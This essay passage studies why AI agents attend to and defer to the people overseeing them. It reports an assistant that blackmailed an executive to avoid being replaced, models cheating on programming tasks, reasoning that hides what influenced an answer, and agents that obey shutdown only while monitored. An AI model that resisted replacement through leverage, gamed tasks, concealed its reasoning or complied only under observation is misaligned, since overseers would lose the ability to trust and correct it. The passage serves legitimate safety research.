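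These patterns can change what the model does. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Slightly strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate to 72%, while strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it to zero.

Sofroniew and colleagues think the model learned most of these emotion representations during pre-training, because it uses them for other characters as well as the assistant. But the assistant threatened the person who could stop its replacement, so its choice of target followed causal power. Its behaviour may have combined an inherited idea of desperation with instrumental reasoning about whom to threaten.

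*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that strengthening fear-related activity in a model that reads images changed how readily the model judged something to be a hazard. But a fear-like pattern doesn't prove that a model treats anyone as a threat to itself. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear as belonging to a user or a fictional character, and that changing such a pattern may affect the model's output only because the pattern helps it predict text. If the "afraid" pattern became active near the tall guard, the model might only be predicting how a person would feel.

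### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

An agent asked why it checked the administrator's schedule would probably answer that she can stop its job. Human text contains many sensible explanations like this one, so a model could give it whether it had reasoned about her power or was following a learned habit.

Written reasoning often omits what influenced an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which cues such as an authority figure's endorsement changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning to reason have mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

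A model may also mention an influence in its reasoning but not to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where 12 open models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The reasoning and the final answer diverged in this way in 55.4% of cases, and the rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The models might have given some of these wrong answers even without the hint.

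Training can make the evidence harder to interpret. In one of OpenAI's tests, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%, between the end of the reinforcement learning that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied and the model's release. The model may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing its reasons down. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that strengthening their model's "desperate" pattern made it cheat more on programming tasks, sometimes with no sign of desperation in its text.

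Self-reports still have some value, since the goals that agents stated in the goal drift study generally matched their behaviour. But an agent can correctly say that it wants to finish a job without knowing why it watches a particular person. Its explanation is most useful when it gives researchers a prediction to test. If the agent says it checks the schedule only to decide when to save files, it should stop checking once backups are automatic.

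### Does the difference matter if the behaviour is the same?

If two agents watch the same people equally closely, the origin of their attention makes no practical difference as long as nothing changes. An agent that perfectly imitated sensible people under every goal and incentive would also count as having derived attention under the definition by dependence, since its behaviour would change in all the same ways.

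Real agents get new tasks and colleagues, and two agents that behaved alike before such a change may behave differently after it. Suppose two agents each open the administrator's schedule in 80% of trials, one from habit and the other because her plans affect its jobs. The company then moves both agents' jobs to servers that a new program controls. The first agent may keep checking her schedule and lose work to the program, while the second should switch to watching the program.

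The difference could matter even more for deference. Suppose both agents stop work whenever the administrator asks. One has a general habit of obeying administrators, and the other obeys because she would notice disobedience and shut it down permanently. They would behave identically in every test where she was watching. If her monitoring system failed, the first would probably still stop, but the second would no longer have a reason to. The inherited habit would then be safer, though an impostor with her title could exploit it.

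Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise a similar concern about models that behave well because they expect oversight. Developers could test for this by switching off monitoring in a simulation, making sure the agent believes monitoring is off, and having the administrator order the agent to stop.
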